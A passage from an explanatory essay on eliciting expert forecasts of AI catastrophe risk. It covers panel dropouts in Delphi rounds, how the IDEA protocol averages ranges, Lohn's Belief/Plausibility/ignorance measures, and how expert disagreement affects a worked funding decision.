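| Feedback shown | Panelists can't learn from arguments they never saw | The panel's median, without reasons |

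The two departures alone reduce the standard deviation to 11.8 points, which accounts for about 70% of the fall. One expert's revision accounts for the rest. The median did not change because one person left from each side of it and that expert remained above it. Measured in log-odds, the spread fell by about a third instead of half.

Expert J may have trusted the others or given in to them. Either way, no new argument from the panel can have caused the change, because the organisers passed none on. The round-one spread therefore best represents the panel's uncertainty.

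This example also shows a danger in excluding dropouts from the final average, as Hemming and colleagues advise in their IDEA guide. Doing so did no harm in the reef study, where most of those who left were too busy to continue and had been about as accurate as everyone else. On a panel about AI risk, it could remove the dissenters, so organisers should report the result with and without the dropouts.

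### Reporting disagreement

A single probability hides whether experts agree, and so do some combined ranges. The IDEA protocol usually averages the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. If one expert expects a milestone between 2030 and 2040 and another expects it between 2080 and 2090, the averaged range is 2055 to 2065, which neither believes. Organisers can instead combine the experts' full probability distributions, which would preserve both peaks. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence on which method performs better as mixed, but combining distributions is clearly better at showing disagreement.

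Even a full list of probabilities leaves out how much each expert thinks is unknown. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) argues that probability represents randomness well but ignorance badly. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know that only one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, since you know only two are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

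For AI risk, Lohn proposes describing each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). The same probability can then represent very different views:

| C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
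| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |

The first expert knows a great deal and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn points out that the two camps in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, even though their probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown.

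These measures could also help explain revisions. If an expert's probability falls from 25% to 10% because a colleague pointed out a safeguard, N should rise. If the probability falls while C and N stay in the same proportion, the numbers are inconsistent and the expert may just have followed the group. Experts could adjust all three figures to look consistent, so this check would provide only weak evidence.

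Combining the measures is more difficult. Suppose two experts give catastrophe certainties of 0.15 and 0.20. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, a standard rule combines them into a Belief of 0.32, higher than either. If both assign the remainder to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the same rule gives 0.042, lower than either. The rule assumes that the experts are separate sources of evidence, so it would count the same evidence twice if they had read the same papers. Lohn recommends a method similar to averaging for such cases, and acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

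There is also no evidence yet that experts can state Belief and Plausibility accurately. Lohn acknowledges that they may be worse at this than at estimating probabilities, which analysts have practised. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Officials have good reasons to want that probability, because they have to compare AI with other dangers and decide what to spend. Any decision to act or wait implies some view of how large the risk is, and if they refuse to choose a number, they rely on one they haven't examined.

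Suppose a programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and officials value the loss at $10 trillion. The programme's expected benefit is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by $1 trillion. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth funding at any probability above 1%. Nine of the eleven experts on the invented panel gave higher figures in round one and another gave exactly 1%, so their disagreement hardly matters to the funding decision.

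If the programme costs $100 billion, it is worth funding only if the estimated risk is above 10%, so the disagreement among experts determines the decision. The median of 5% is below that threshold. But an official who weights every expert equally and wants to minimise expected losses should use the mean, which fell from 14.0% in round one to 9.2% in round two. Two departures and one unexplained revision would therefore have reversed the decision to fund the programme, and an official who received only the final figure could not tell.
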